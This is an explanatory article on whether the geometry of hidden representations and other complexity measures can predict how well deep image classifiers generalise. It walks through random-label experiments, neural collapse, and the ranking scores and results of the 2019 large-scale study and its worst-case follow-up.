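# Predicting how well deep networks generalise from the geometry of their representations

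## The generalisation gap and the geometry of representations

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on data it was not trained on. Deep neural networks, which pass each input through many layers of simple units, often generalise well, but there is no reliable way to calculate from theory how well a particular network will do. Researchers usually measure it on examples held back from training. Some have instead tried to predict it from what happens inside the network. Each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, and the lists for many inputs form clouds of points. The geometry of these clouds, meaning their size, shape and distance from one another, may predict how well the network will do on new data.

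Most of the work concerns image classification. CIFAR-10, a standard data set, consists of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Researchers normally train on 50,000 and keep 10,000 for testing. A network's training error is the fraction of the training images it misclassifies, and its test error is the same fraction for the test images. The test error estimates the probability of misclassifying an example drawn at random from the distribution that produced the training data, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call the true risk in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

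The generalisation gap is the error on new data from the training distribution minus the error on the training data. A network that misclassifies 1% of its training images and 9% of its test images has an estimated gap of 8 percentage points. The definition assumes that training and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. A network with a small gap can still be a poor classifier. For example, one with 40% training error and 41% test error has an estimated gap of one point.

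### Random labels

A network with a low training error can have almost any generalisation gap. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes, then training standard networks without changing the training settings. The networks fitted the random labels, which they could do only by memorising them, because the labels bear no relation to the images. Memorising them does not help a network classify new images. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

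| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 units | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

On CIFAR-10, the Inception network reached zero training error with both true and random labels, but the gap between training and test error was about 14 points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. Guessing among the ten classes would also give a test error of 90%. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes, training accuracy on random labels still reached 95.20%. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the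 share of random labels grew.

The problem is smaller with the real labels used in practice than with random ones, but it does not disappear. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020), which describes a contest in predicting generalisation, reports pairs of networks with the same architecture and 100% training accuracy whose test accuracies differ by up to 20 points. The differences came from choices such as the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the learning rate and the batch size.

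Networks that fit the same training labels can still disagree on new images, as a newer version of the random-label experiment shows. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks ended up agreeing on nearly every training image. On test images, their predictions grew more confident and diverged more as training went on. Twenty networks trained on the true labels differed little on both the training and test images.

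Researchers disagree about how puzzling all this is. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than modern deep learning, can also fit noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalise reasonably. Wilson argues that long-standing theory covers such cases. One of its bounds adds to the training error a term that grows with the number of bits needed to store the trained model and shrinks with the number of training examples, so it can give a good guarantee for a huge network if that network is compressible. Sterkenburg and colleagues are less satisfied with explanations based on the simplicity of an individual trained model, because in their view these lack a provable connection to generalisation. Geometric measurements also describe individual networks, and most of the evidence for them has to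 come from experiments.

A generalisation measure is a number computed from a trained network and its training data, meant to rank networks by generalisation gap. The literature also calls it a complexity measure, with the convention that a lower value should go with a smaller gap. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which scored about forty measures on more than 10,000 networks, adds the condition that a measure may not use held-out validation data. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) sets three further criteria for a good measure. It should be much lower for networks trained on true labels than for those trained on random ones, track differences in generalisation among networks that all have zero training error, and fall in the cases where adding hidden units improves generalisation.

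### Representations as clouds of points

A representation is the vector of activations that a layer produces for one input. If the layer has 512 units, the representation is a point in a 512-dimensional space. The penultimate layer matters most in this literature because only a linear map lies between it and the class scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The network therefore classifies well only if flat boundaries separate the representations of different classes at that layer.

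All inputs of one class produce a cloud of points, which researchers call a class manifold. In mathematics the word suggests a smooth surface, but here it can simply mean a set of points. For example, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, built a manifold for each of 100 classes from 50 images per class, separately at every layer.

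Two dimensions are enough to show how one describes a cloud. Suppose a layer has two units and four cat photographs produce the points (5, 5), (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 4). Their mean μ is (3, 3). The covariance matrix summarises how the points zᵢ scatter around it:

C = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ

For the cats, both diagonal entries are 2.5, the variance of each unit. The off-diagonal entries are 1.5, which is positive because the two units tend to rise and fall together. The eigenvalues of C are the variances along the cloud's long and short axes, which are 4 along the rising diagonal and 1 at right angles to it. The standard deviations are the square roots, 2 and 1, so the cloud is twice as long as it is wide. The eigenvalues add up to 5, the average squared distance of a point from the mean.

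If four dog photographs produce a cloud of the same shape around (9, 3), the midpoint between the two class means is (6, 3), and each mean lies at a squared distance of 9 from it. Dividing the spread within classes by the spread between them gives 5/9, or about 0.56. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses this ratio to measure how tightly real networks cluster their classes. A ratio is preferable to the raw spread because the scale of activations is arbitrary. Multiplying every activation in the penultimate layer by ten and dividing the final weights by ten increases the variance a hundredfold without changing any decision.

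In a layer of 512 units, the covariance matrix has 512 eigenvalues. If a handful are large and the rest are close to zero, the cloud varies little in most directions. The covariance matrix doesn't fully determine the cloud's shape. A ring of points and a filled disc can have the same covariance matrix, and so can one broad clump and two narrow ones. This is partly why the field has more than one definition of a cloud's dimension.

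### Compact clouds and room for new points

The simplest form of the geometric hypothesis is that a network generalises better when its class clouds are compact and far apart, because new points can then fall farther from the training points without crossing a boundary. In the example, the vertical line at 6 separates cats from dogs without error, and the nearest cat, at (5, 5), is one unit from the line. A new cat photograph 1.5 units to the right of that point would be classified as a dog. If both clouds were half as large around the same means, the nearest cat would be at (4, 4), and a new point displaced by the same 1.5 units would stay on the correct side. Training error is zero in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

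Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that a network that gives similar representations to similar objects has probably picked up what defines the object. Some theory supports this idea. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, derived bounds on the generalisation error in which the concentration and separation of the representations are central. *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the same intuition to graph neural networks.

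The arithmetic with the cats assumes that a new cat lands near the old cats, and that the size of its displacement does not depend on how the network made the cloud compact. Memorisation breaks this assumption. In one experiment in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), networks trained on completely random CIFAR-10 labels, and large enough to fit them, pulled images with the same label into tight, maximally separated clusters. Researchers call the extreme form of this shrinking neural collapse. Stephenson and colleagues found a similar pattern after permuting some of the labels in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In the late layers of the trained networks, groups of images that shared only a random label had shrunk in both radius and dimension.

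Compactness of the training data in the last layers is therefore poor evidence of a small gap. The hypothesis may still hold for other layers or other images. Stephenson and colleagues found that the early layers changed little during memorisation and still grouped images by their true class, so the choice of layer could matter a great deal. Natekar and Sharma also suspect that the penultimate layer may look compact whatever the gap. The choice of images matters too, because Hui and colleagues found that the clusters collapse on training images but not on test images.

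### Three targets and two kinds of shift

Claims that geometry "predicts generalisation" can refer to three quantities: the generalisation gap, test accuracy, and accuracy after the data distribution changes. The gap and test accuracy can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose one network has 100% training accuracy and 85% test accuracy, and another has 90% and 84%. The gaps are 15 points and 6 points, so a perfect predictor of the gap would rank the second network higher, even though it makes more mistakes on new images. The two rankings coincide when every network has the same training error. To avoid this confusion in the 2020 competition, Jiang and colleagues trained the networks to nearly 100% training accuracy or to a fixed training loss.

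Accuracy after a distribution shift is a separate matter, and the word "shift" covers two situations. In a label-preserving shift, the inputs change but the classes stay the same, as when a camera ages or the photographs come from another source. Even a mild change can lower accuracy substantially. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Gains on the old test sets carried over to the new ones and were larger there, so ordinary test accuracy is a strong baseline for any geometric predictor under shifts of this type.

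In a class-level shift, the test classes are new to the network. A network trained on CIFAR-10 has no output for "tulip", so its errors on tulips cannot be counted directly. Researchers instead freeze the network, take the representations from one layer, and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on them with labelled examples of the new classes. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and used it mainly to inspect networks on their original classes. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probe's error on ImageNet fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Applied to new classes, a probe evaluates the representation without using the network's original classifier.

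Test accuracy alone does not show how well a network will do on classes it was not trained on. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained many networks on data sets such as CIFAR-10 and probed them on classes from others such as CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly identical training and test accuracy could differ markedly on the new classes, depending on their training settings.

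### The held-out test set as a baseline

Anyone with a labelled test set can estimate how often a network errs, but this doesn't explain why it errs. A predictor that worked across architectures and data sets would point to whatever makes networks generalise. It would also be useful when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues note that images set aside for choosing between models cannot be used for training. In deployment, the relevant data may not exist yet or may arrive without labels.

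The held-out set is a demanding standard for predicting the gap or test accuracy, because it estimates both precisely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives a formula that also applies to image classifiers. If a model answers a fraction p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 90% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89.4% to 90.6%. The estimated gap has the same standard error, since the training error of a finished network is a known number. The difference between two such networks has a standard error of about 0.42 points if each has its own test images, and 0.3 points if they share the images and their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

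Small test sets give less precise estimates but are still useful. With 100 images, the standard error at 90% accuracy is 3 points. The largest spread that Jiang and colleagues mention for networks of one architecture is from 70% to 90% accuracy. Two networks with those true accuracies would still differ by more than three standard errors on separate samples of 100 images. A geometric measure that can only distinguish networks this far apart therefore saves its user from labelling about a hundred images.

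A held-out set no longer gives a reliable estimate of accuracy once the data shift, because its standard error accounts only for new draws from the original distribution. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points, which is ten to fifty times the standard error of 0.3 points for a 90% score on 10,000 images.

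## How a 2019 study scored forty measures on 10,000 networks

Most papers that propose a generalisation measure test it on a few networks, so it is hard to tell whether the measure would work on others. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang and colleagues computed about forty measures on the same large collection of networks and scored them all by the same rules. Other researchers still use their procedure as a template. For example, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) adapted it to corrupted and perturbed images in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*.

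Jiang and colleagues tested how well each measure correlated with the generalisation gap across many networks, and designed the experiment to remove as many misleading correlations as they could. They did not use random labels to create differences between networks, because networks trained on them are not typical of ordinary practice. Two other ways to judge a measure have weaknesses. The first is to look at the generalisation bound that many measures come from, a theorem that puts an upper limit on the error on new data, usually the training error plus a term that grows with the measure. A tight bound would be strong evidence, but almost all existing bounds are vacuous for deep networks, meaning that the limit is above 100% error. The second is to add the measure to the training objective as a penalty and see whether the gap shrinks. If it doesn't, the measure may still be a good one, because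 the penalty may have made training harder or the optimiser may already have been keeping the measure low.

### The networks and the stopping rule

The networks varied in seven hyperparameters, which are settings that the experimenter chooses before training. Each had three possible values.

| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Number of images behind each update of the weights | 32, 64, 128 |
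| Dropout | Probability of switching off a unit during training | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Learning rate | Size of each update | Three per optimiser, such as 0.01, 0.032 and 0.1 |
| Depth | Number of blocks, each with three convolutional layers | 2, 4, 8 |
| Width | Number of channels in each layer | 192, 384, 768 |
| Weight decay | Strength of the penalty on large weights | Three per optimiser, such as 0, 0.0001 and 0.0005 |
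| Optimiser | Rule for updating the weights | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |

Jiang and colleagues trained one network for every combination, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They also repeated this experiment five times and ran it once on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a data set of photographed digits, bringing the total to more than 10,000 networks.

Each network trained until its cross-entropy on the training images reached 0.01. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so a value of 0.01 corresponds to a p of about 99%. Fewer than 5% of the networks did not reach this value, and these were excluded from the analysis.

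The stopping rule keeps a measure from scoring well just because it is closely related to the training loss. After a fixed number of passes through the data, a network that trains quickly has fitted its training images more closely than one that trains slowly. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the training loss alone could then predict generalisation very well. They left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Networks trained with it usually generalise better but often could not reach a cross-entropy of 0.01. A measure that reflected the training loss could therefore have ranked networks correctly just by separating those trained with augmentation from those trained without it.

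A common stopping point also makes comparisons of norms, which measure the overall size of the weights, fairer. As Neyshabur and colleagues explain, a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still reduce its cross-entropy by increasing its scores, which requires larger weights. If networks continue training for different lengths of time, their norms mostly reflect how long each one trained.

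Nearly all the networks in the analysis classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, so their generalisation gaps were almost the same as their test errors. The 2019 results therefore apply to predicting either quantity, but only for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly.

### Kendall's τ

The scores depend only on the order in which a measure ranks the networks, so its units and scale do not matter. The simplest score is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that dates from 1938. Each pair of networks counts +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, −1 if it has the smaller gap, and 0 if there is a tie. τ is the average over all pairs:

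τ = [2 / n(n − 1)] Σ sign(μᵢ − μⱼ) × sign(gᵢ − gⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here n is the number of networks, μᵢ is the measure's value for network i, and gᵢ is that network's generalisation gap. τ is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Four invented networks are enough to show the calculation:

| Network | Depth | Learning rate | Measure | Gap (points) |
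|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 blocks | Low | 7 | 16 |
| B | 2 blocks | High | 8 | 14 |
| C | 8 blocks | Low | 3 | 11 |
| D | 8 blocks | High | 4 | 9 |

The four networks form six pairs. A and B count −1, as do C and D, because in each pair the network with the higher measure has the smaller gap. The other four pairs (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D) count +1, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which here is two thirds.

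All four correct pairs compare a shallow network with a deep one. The measure is higher for the shallow networks, which have larger gaps, but it gets the effect of the learning rate wrong both times, which τ alone doesn't show.

### Changing one hyperparameter at a time

Jiang and colleagues introduced a second score, Ψ, to separate the effects of the hyperparameters. For each hyperparameter, they sorted the networks into groups that differed only in that setting, computed τ within each group, and averaged the results. This gives a coefficient ψ for each hyperparameter, and Ψ is the average of all seven:

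ψᵢ = average of τ over all groups that differ only in hyperparameter i

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇)/7

In the invented example, A and C differ only in depth, as do B and D. Both pairs are in the right order, so ψ for depth is 1. A and B differ only in learning rate, as do C and D. Both of these pairs are in the wrong order, so ψ for the learning rate is −1. Averaging the two coefficients gives Ψ = 0, even though τ is 0.33. The other two pairs, A with D and B with C, don't count towards Ψ because they differ in both settings.

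The full grid contains 729 groups of three networks for each hyperparameter. With three pairs in each group and seven hyperparameters, Ψ depends on about 15,300 pairs of networks, while τ depends on all 2.4 million.

The paper considers a hypothetical measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth but orders networks of equal depth at random. On the real CIFAR-10 networks, this measure would get a respectable-looking τ of 0.362, close to the path norm's 0.373, but a Ψ of only 0.11. Depth has a large influence on τ because two thirds of all pairs differ in depth, but it supplies only one of the seven coefficients in Ψ.

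Ψ is still an average, so a high value can hide settings in which a measure always fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore scored measures by their worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They also object that Ψ includes pairs whose gaps differ by less than the sampling noise of the test set. This problem is greatest for width. In their experiments, only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths remained after they removed the noisy ones. A low ψ for width may therefore be due to noise in the test set rather than a fault in the measure.

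### Conditional mutual information

A measure can correlate with the gap without having anything to do with why networks generalise. Increasing dropout, for example, might reduce the gap and separately change the size of the weights. The third score is meant to detect such cases using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

The calculation starts with two variables for each pair of networks. V_μ is +1 if the first network has the higher measure and −1 otherwise, and V_g is the same for the gap. Their mutual information is:

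I(V_μ; V_g) = Σ p(v_μ, v_g) log [p(v_μ, v_g) / (p(v_μ) p(v_g))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of signs, and p is the fraction of pairs with each combination. The next step is to choose a set S of hyperparameters and calculate the information separately for pairs with the same values of S. If S contains only depth, for instance, one calculation covers all pairs in which the first network has two blocks and the second has eight. The average over these calculations is the conditional mutual information. Dividing it by H(V_g | S), the uncertainty about V_g that remains once S is known, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is the lowest value over all sets of at most two hyperparameters:

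K(μ) = min over S of I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S)

The depth-only measure from the thought experiment scores zero. When every pair compares a two-block network with an eight-block one, the measure ranks them the same way each time, so it gives no information about which network in a pair has the larger gap.

A measure can put most pairs in the right order and still score low on this scale. If the two signs are equally common and a measure orders a fraction q of the pairs correctly, its score before any conditioning is 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q). This is about 0.17 for q = 0.74. It is the same for q = 0.26, so K has to be read alongside τ or Ψ, which show whether the measure is usually right or usually wrong.

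Jiang and colleagues describe the score only as a step towards finding causes. They could not condition on all seven hyperparameters, because both the information and the remaining uncertainty would then be zero. They stopped at two to save computation. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that K can therefore be positive for a measure with no causal link to generalisation, if three or more hyperparameters each affect both the measure and the gap. The organisers of the 2020 competition nevertheless used a version of this score to rank the entries.

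### A noisy oracle for comparison

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also scored a "noisy oracle", the true generalisation gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 or 5 percentage points. A small held-out test set would give estimates of similar quality. For a network with 80% test accuracy, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 2 points with 400 test images and 5 points with 64.

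The table gives the main results for CIFAR-10.

| Measure | τ | Ψ | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.013 |
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Inverse output margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.005 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
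| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.023 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.022 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Oracle with 5 points of noise | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |
| Oracle with 2 points of noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |

Magnitude-aware sharpness beats the 2-point oracle on Ψ, a comparison the paper stresses. On τ and K it falls far short of that oracle and is only slightly ahead of the 5-point one. By those two scores, the best measure in the study is about as informative as 64 labelled test images per network. The results differ probably because networks that differ in a single setting often have similar gaps, so noise of 2 points can easily reverse their order. Gaps across the whole grid are further apart, so the same noise has less effect on the order.

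### Parameter counts, norms and output margins

The parameter count is the number of weights in the network. It changes only with depth and width and is tied in all other comparisons, so five of its seven coefficients are zero. The others are −0.909 for depth and −0.171 for width, which gives Ψ = (−0.909 − 0.171)/7 = −0.154. The negative sign means networks with more weights had smaller gaps, the opposite of what classical theory suggests. A measure based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way, had the same Ψ.

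The spectral bound did much worse. The spectral norm of a layer, ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, and multiplying the norms of all the layers limits how much the whole network can stretch it. The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The main part of the bound combines the two with the output margin γ:

(Π ‖Wᵢ‖₂²) × (Σ ‖Wⱼ‖_F² / ‖Wⱼ‖₂²) / γ²

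A larger value should go with a larger gap, but all seven coefficients were negative. This is partly because the product tends to grow with every added layer, while deeper networks had smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting the product of the spectral norms alone for depth. The depth coefficient changed from −0.909 to 0.909, but Ψ was still −0.223 because the measure still failed for dropout, learning rate and the other hyperparameters. They suggest that dropout may increase the norms of the weights while reducing the gap.

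This result contrasts with an earlier test by Neyshabur and colleagues, in which a spectral measure was always higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true ones, as it should be. Evidently, a measure can pass that test and still fail to rank networks trained on true labels.

A measure that consistently ranks networks in the wrong order is still informative. One version of the spectral bound replaces the size of the weights with their distance from their initial values. It has a Ψ of −0.508, and its K of 0.056 is the highest of any measure in the appendix, slightly above magnitude-aware sharpness. Someone who only wanted to rank these particular networks could reverse its sign, but the theory behind the bound gives no reason to do so.

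The path norm was the best of the main norm-based measures. To calculate it, one multiplies the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, then adds up the products. In practice, one can square all the weights, feed in an input of ones, and sum the outputs. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's does not change the path norm, nor does it change any prediction in a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The main results give the path norm a Ψ of 0.311 and positive coefficients for all seven hyperparameters, but an appendix table gives a Ψ of 0.280 and a negative coefficient for dropout. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, later found that small changes in the optimiser or learning rate can reverse the path norm's trend.

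The output margin of a training image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Unlike the distance to the decision boundary, it increases tenfold if the final weights are multiplied by ten. The study's measure is 1/γ², where γ is the 10th percentile of the margins over the training set. Its Ψ of 0.121 suggests that larger margins are weakly associated with smaller gaps, but this is uncertain because the appendix lists the same coefficients with the opposite signs, and a Ψ of −0.121. The stopping rule may partly explain the weak result. Cross-entropy depends on the same scores as the margin, so training every network to the same cross-entropy probably removes much of the variation in margins. The final cross-entropy still had a Ψ of 0.147 because the networks did not all stop at exactly 0.01.

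### Sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds

Sharpness is the sensitivity of a network's training loss to small changes in its weights. PAC-Bayes theory connects this sensitivity with generalisation. It requires a probability distribution over the weights that does not depend on the training data, called the prior, and a second distribution, the posterior, that may depend on them. In the simplest case, the posterior is the trained weights plus random noise. With m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

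average error on new data ≤ average training error + √{[KL + log(m/δ)] / [2(m − 1)]}

Both averages are over networks drawn from the posterior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If the prior and posterior are normal distributions centred on w₀ and the trained weights w, both with variance σ² for each weight, then KL = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ². When a network is in a flat region of the loss, σ can be large without causing many more training errors, and a larger σ reduces KL and therefore the bound.

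Jiang and colleagues searched for the largest σ at which the average training error stayed at or below 10%. The PAC-Bayes measure in the table is then ‖w‖² / 4σ² plus small terms. For worst-case sharpness, they replaced random noise with a search for the most damaging change in which no weight moved by more than α.

Magnitude-aware sharpness limits the change to each weight to roughly a fixed fraction α′ of the weight's size, and the measure is 1/α′². This helps with the rescaling problem described for the path norm. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but it changes the effect of a fixed-size perturbation. A perturbation proportional to each weight's size has the same effect before and after the rescaling.

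The coefficients of magnitude-aware sharpness were all positive, ranging from 0.148 for dropout to 0.824 for depth. If ties are ignored, its Ψ of 0.516 means that it ordered about 76% of the pairs correctly. Ψ was also stable, averaging 0.512 over the five CIFAR-10 runs and 0.517 on SVHN.

Theory suggests combining sharpness with the norm of the weights, but removing the norm changed Ψ only slightly, from 0.398 to 0.406 for the worst-case measure and from 0.360 to 0.346 for PAC-Bayes. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, argue that merging the two quantities into one number may lose information. They kept them separate and made a prediction only when one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another. With suitable definitions, the pair explained differences in generalisation well in many but not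 all settings. The size of the perturbation usually mattered much more than the choice of curvature statistic, and very small perturbations could fail where larger ones succeeded.

Sharpness has not predicted generalisation as well in some newer networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested a version that also scales with the weights. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across their experiments, sharpness tended to vary with training settings such as the learning rate, and those settings improved generalisation in some cases and harmed it in others.

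Even within the 2019 study, the ranking of measures depends on when training stops. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the Ψ of magnitude-aware sharpness fell by half, to 0.256. The path norm became the best measure, with its Ψ rising to 0.345.

Some of the measures describe training itself. The gradient is the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and gradient noise is its variance across training examples. Gradient noise at the end of training had a Ψ of 0.292, with positive coefficients for all seven hyperparameters. The number of steps needed to reach a cross-entropy of 0.1 had a Ψ of −0.279, so networks that took more steps to reach it tended to have smaller gaps.

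Dziugaite and colleagues, who used different hyperparameter ranges and no dropout, reproduced some of these averages. The path norm and the flatness measures from PAC-Bayes theory again did well, and the spectral measures did badly. But no measure predicted how changes in depth affected generalisation on CIFAR-10 much better than chance, whereas several had predicted this very well in the 2019 study.

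### The missing measures of hidden representations

None of the measures defined in the appendix describes the shape of hidden representations. Most depend on the number or size of the weights, the effect of perturbing them, or the course of training. The margin, entropy and cross-entropy depend only on the network's outputs. The appendix tables also include the size of the gradient with respect to the input, which reflects sensitivity to small changes in the image. Its average Ψ was 0.337. Jiang and colleagues mention that margins can be defined at any layer, but they tested only output margins and left hidden-layer margins to other work.

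The study therefore provides a way to test geometric measures, but no evidence for or against them. One can also compute the spread or dimension of a class manifold from a trained network and its training data, so the same three scores apply. The comparison would cover only small convolutional networks and two image data sets with ten classes each. It would also be difficult, because a network with a cross-entropy of 0.01 already separates almost all of its training images by class at the penultimate layer. A geometric measure would have to detect finer differences there or be computed at earlier layers.

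## Worst-case and stability tests of generalisation measures

Dziugaite and colleagues scored measures by their worst case because they think an average, such as the 2019 study's τ or Ψ, is the wrong test of a theory. A measure that captures why networks generalise should predict the effect of every change in the range it is meant to cover.

They do not expect a measure to predict generalisation under every conceivable change. Their example is the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its error has an upper bound that grows with the length of its weight vector. But multiplying the weights by ten after training changes no prediction, so the length cannot be what causes the errors. The length is informative only because the training algorithm makes it depend on the data. Such a measure is still useful if it works throughout a limited range of settings.

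### Environments and sign-error

An environment is a pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as four and five blocks of layers with everything else equal. Dziugaite and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds at each setting, so an environment contains 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error of a measure C in environment e is the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order:

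SE(e, C) = ½ × average of [1 − sign(G′ − G) × sign(C′ − C)]

G and C are the generalisation gap and the measure for the network at the first setting, and G′ and C′ are the same quantities at the second. A correctly ordered pair adds 0 to the average and a wrongly ordered one adds 1, so guessing gives 0.5. The robust sign-error is the highest value in any environment:

robust SE(C) = max over e of SE(e, C)

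An invented measure shows how the two can differ:

| Environment | Pairs in the wrong order | Sign-error |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 or 50,000 training images | 0 of 100 | 0.00 |
| Learning rate 0.001 or 0.01 | 2 of 100 | 0.02 |
| 200 or 400 channels | 8 of 100 | 0.08 |
| 2 or 3 blocks | 10 of 100 | 0.10 |
| 4 or 5 blocks | 100 of 100 | 1.00 |

The measure's mean sign-error is 0.24. A score of Ψ corresponds to a mean sign-error of (1 − Ψ)/2, so this measure would score 0.52, about the same as magnitude-aware sharpness, the best of the main measures in 2019. But its robust sign-error is 1, and anyone who used it to choose between four and five blocks would choose wrongly every time.

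Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures adapted from the 2019 study. They trained networks with every combination of five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes and two data sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With ten seeds for each of the 1,000 combinations, this made 10,000 networks. If each pair of settings counts once in each direction, there are 16,000 environments and 1.6 million pairs of networks.

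The networks differ from the earlier ones in other ways besides the lack of dropout. All of them were trained using SGD with momentum and no weight decay. The widest network had only twice as many channels as the narrowest, compared with four times as many in 2019. Training set size is a new variable, and the main analysis pools the two data sets.

### Results by training-set size, depth and width

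All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1. Each of them predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one environment.

Judging a measure by its worst sign-error is severe, because it can fail on a single environment among thousands. Also, a measure that hardly varies between random seeds will order nearly all the pairs in an environment the same way, so its sign-error will often be close to 0 or 1. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also looked at the 90th percentile of the sign-errors and at each hyperparameter separately.

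Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the generalisation gap. Every measure was divided by the square root of the number of training examples, but this did not guarantee a correct prediction because the numerator can also grow with more data. Some products of Frobenius norms grew fast enough to wrongly predict a larger gap, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

Generalisation was much harder to predict when depth changed. Many measures failed in most of the depth environments, and the exceptions were measures derived from PAC-Bayes theory. Magnitude-aware flatness, which uses random perturbations of the weights and is closely related to the 2019 favourite, did well between three and four blocks but failed completely between four and five. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. When only the SVHN results were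 considered, the path norm made no errors in any depth environment.

Width produced few usable comparisons because of the filter for noise in the test set. Dziugaite and colleagues kept a pair only if

(1 − 2e^(−2mε²))² > 0.5

where m is the number of test images and ε is half the difference between the two estimated gaps. The left side is a lower limit on the probability that the estimated order is correct. With 10,000 images, the rule discards pairs whose gaps differ by less than about 2 percentage points. Environments with too few remaining pairs were dropped as well. Changing the width rarely moved the gap that far, because even the narrowest networks had many more weights than they needed, which is why only 328 of 4,000 environments survived. The filter is cautious and probably removed some real differences too. In the environments that remained, every measure had a robust sign-error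 close to 1.

Both studies found that the path norm and the flatness measures predicted generalisation well on average. Both also found that most measures predicted the effect of width on CIFAR-10 poorly on average, while the path norm and magnitude-aware flatness did better.

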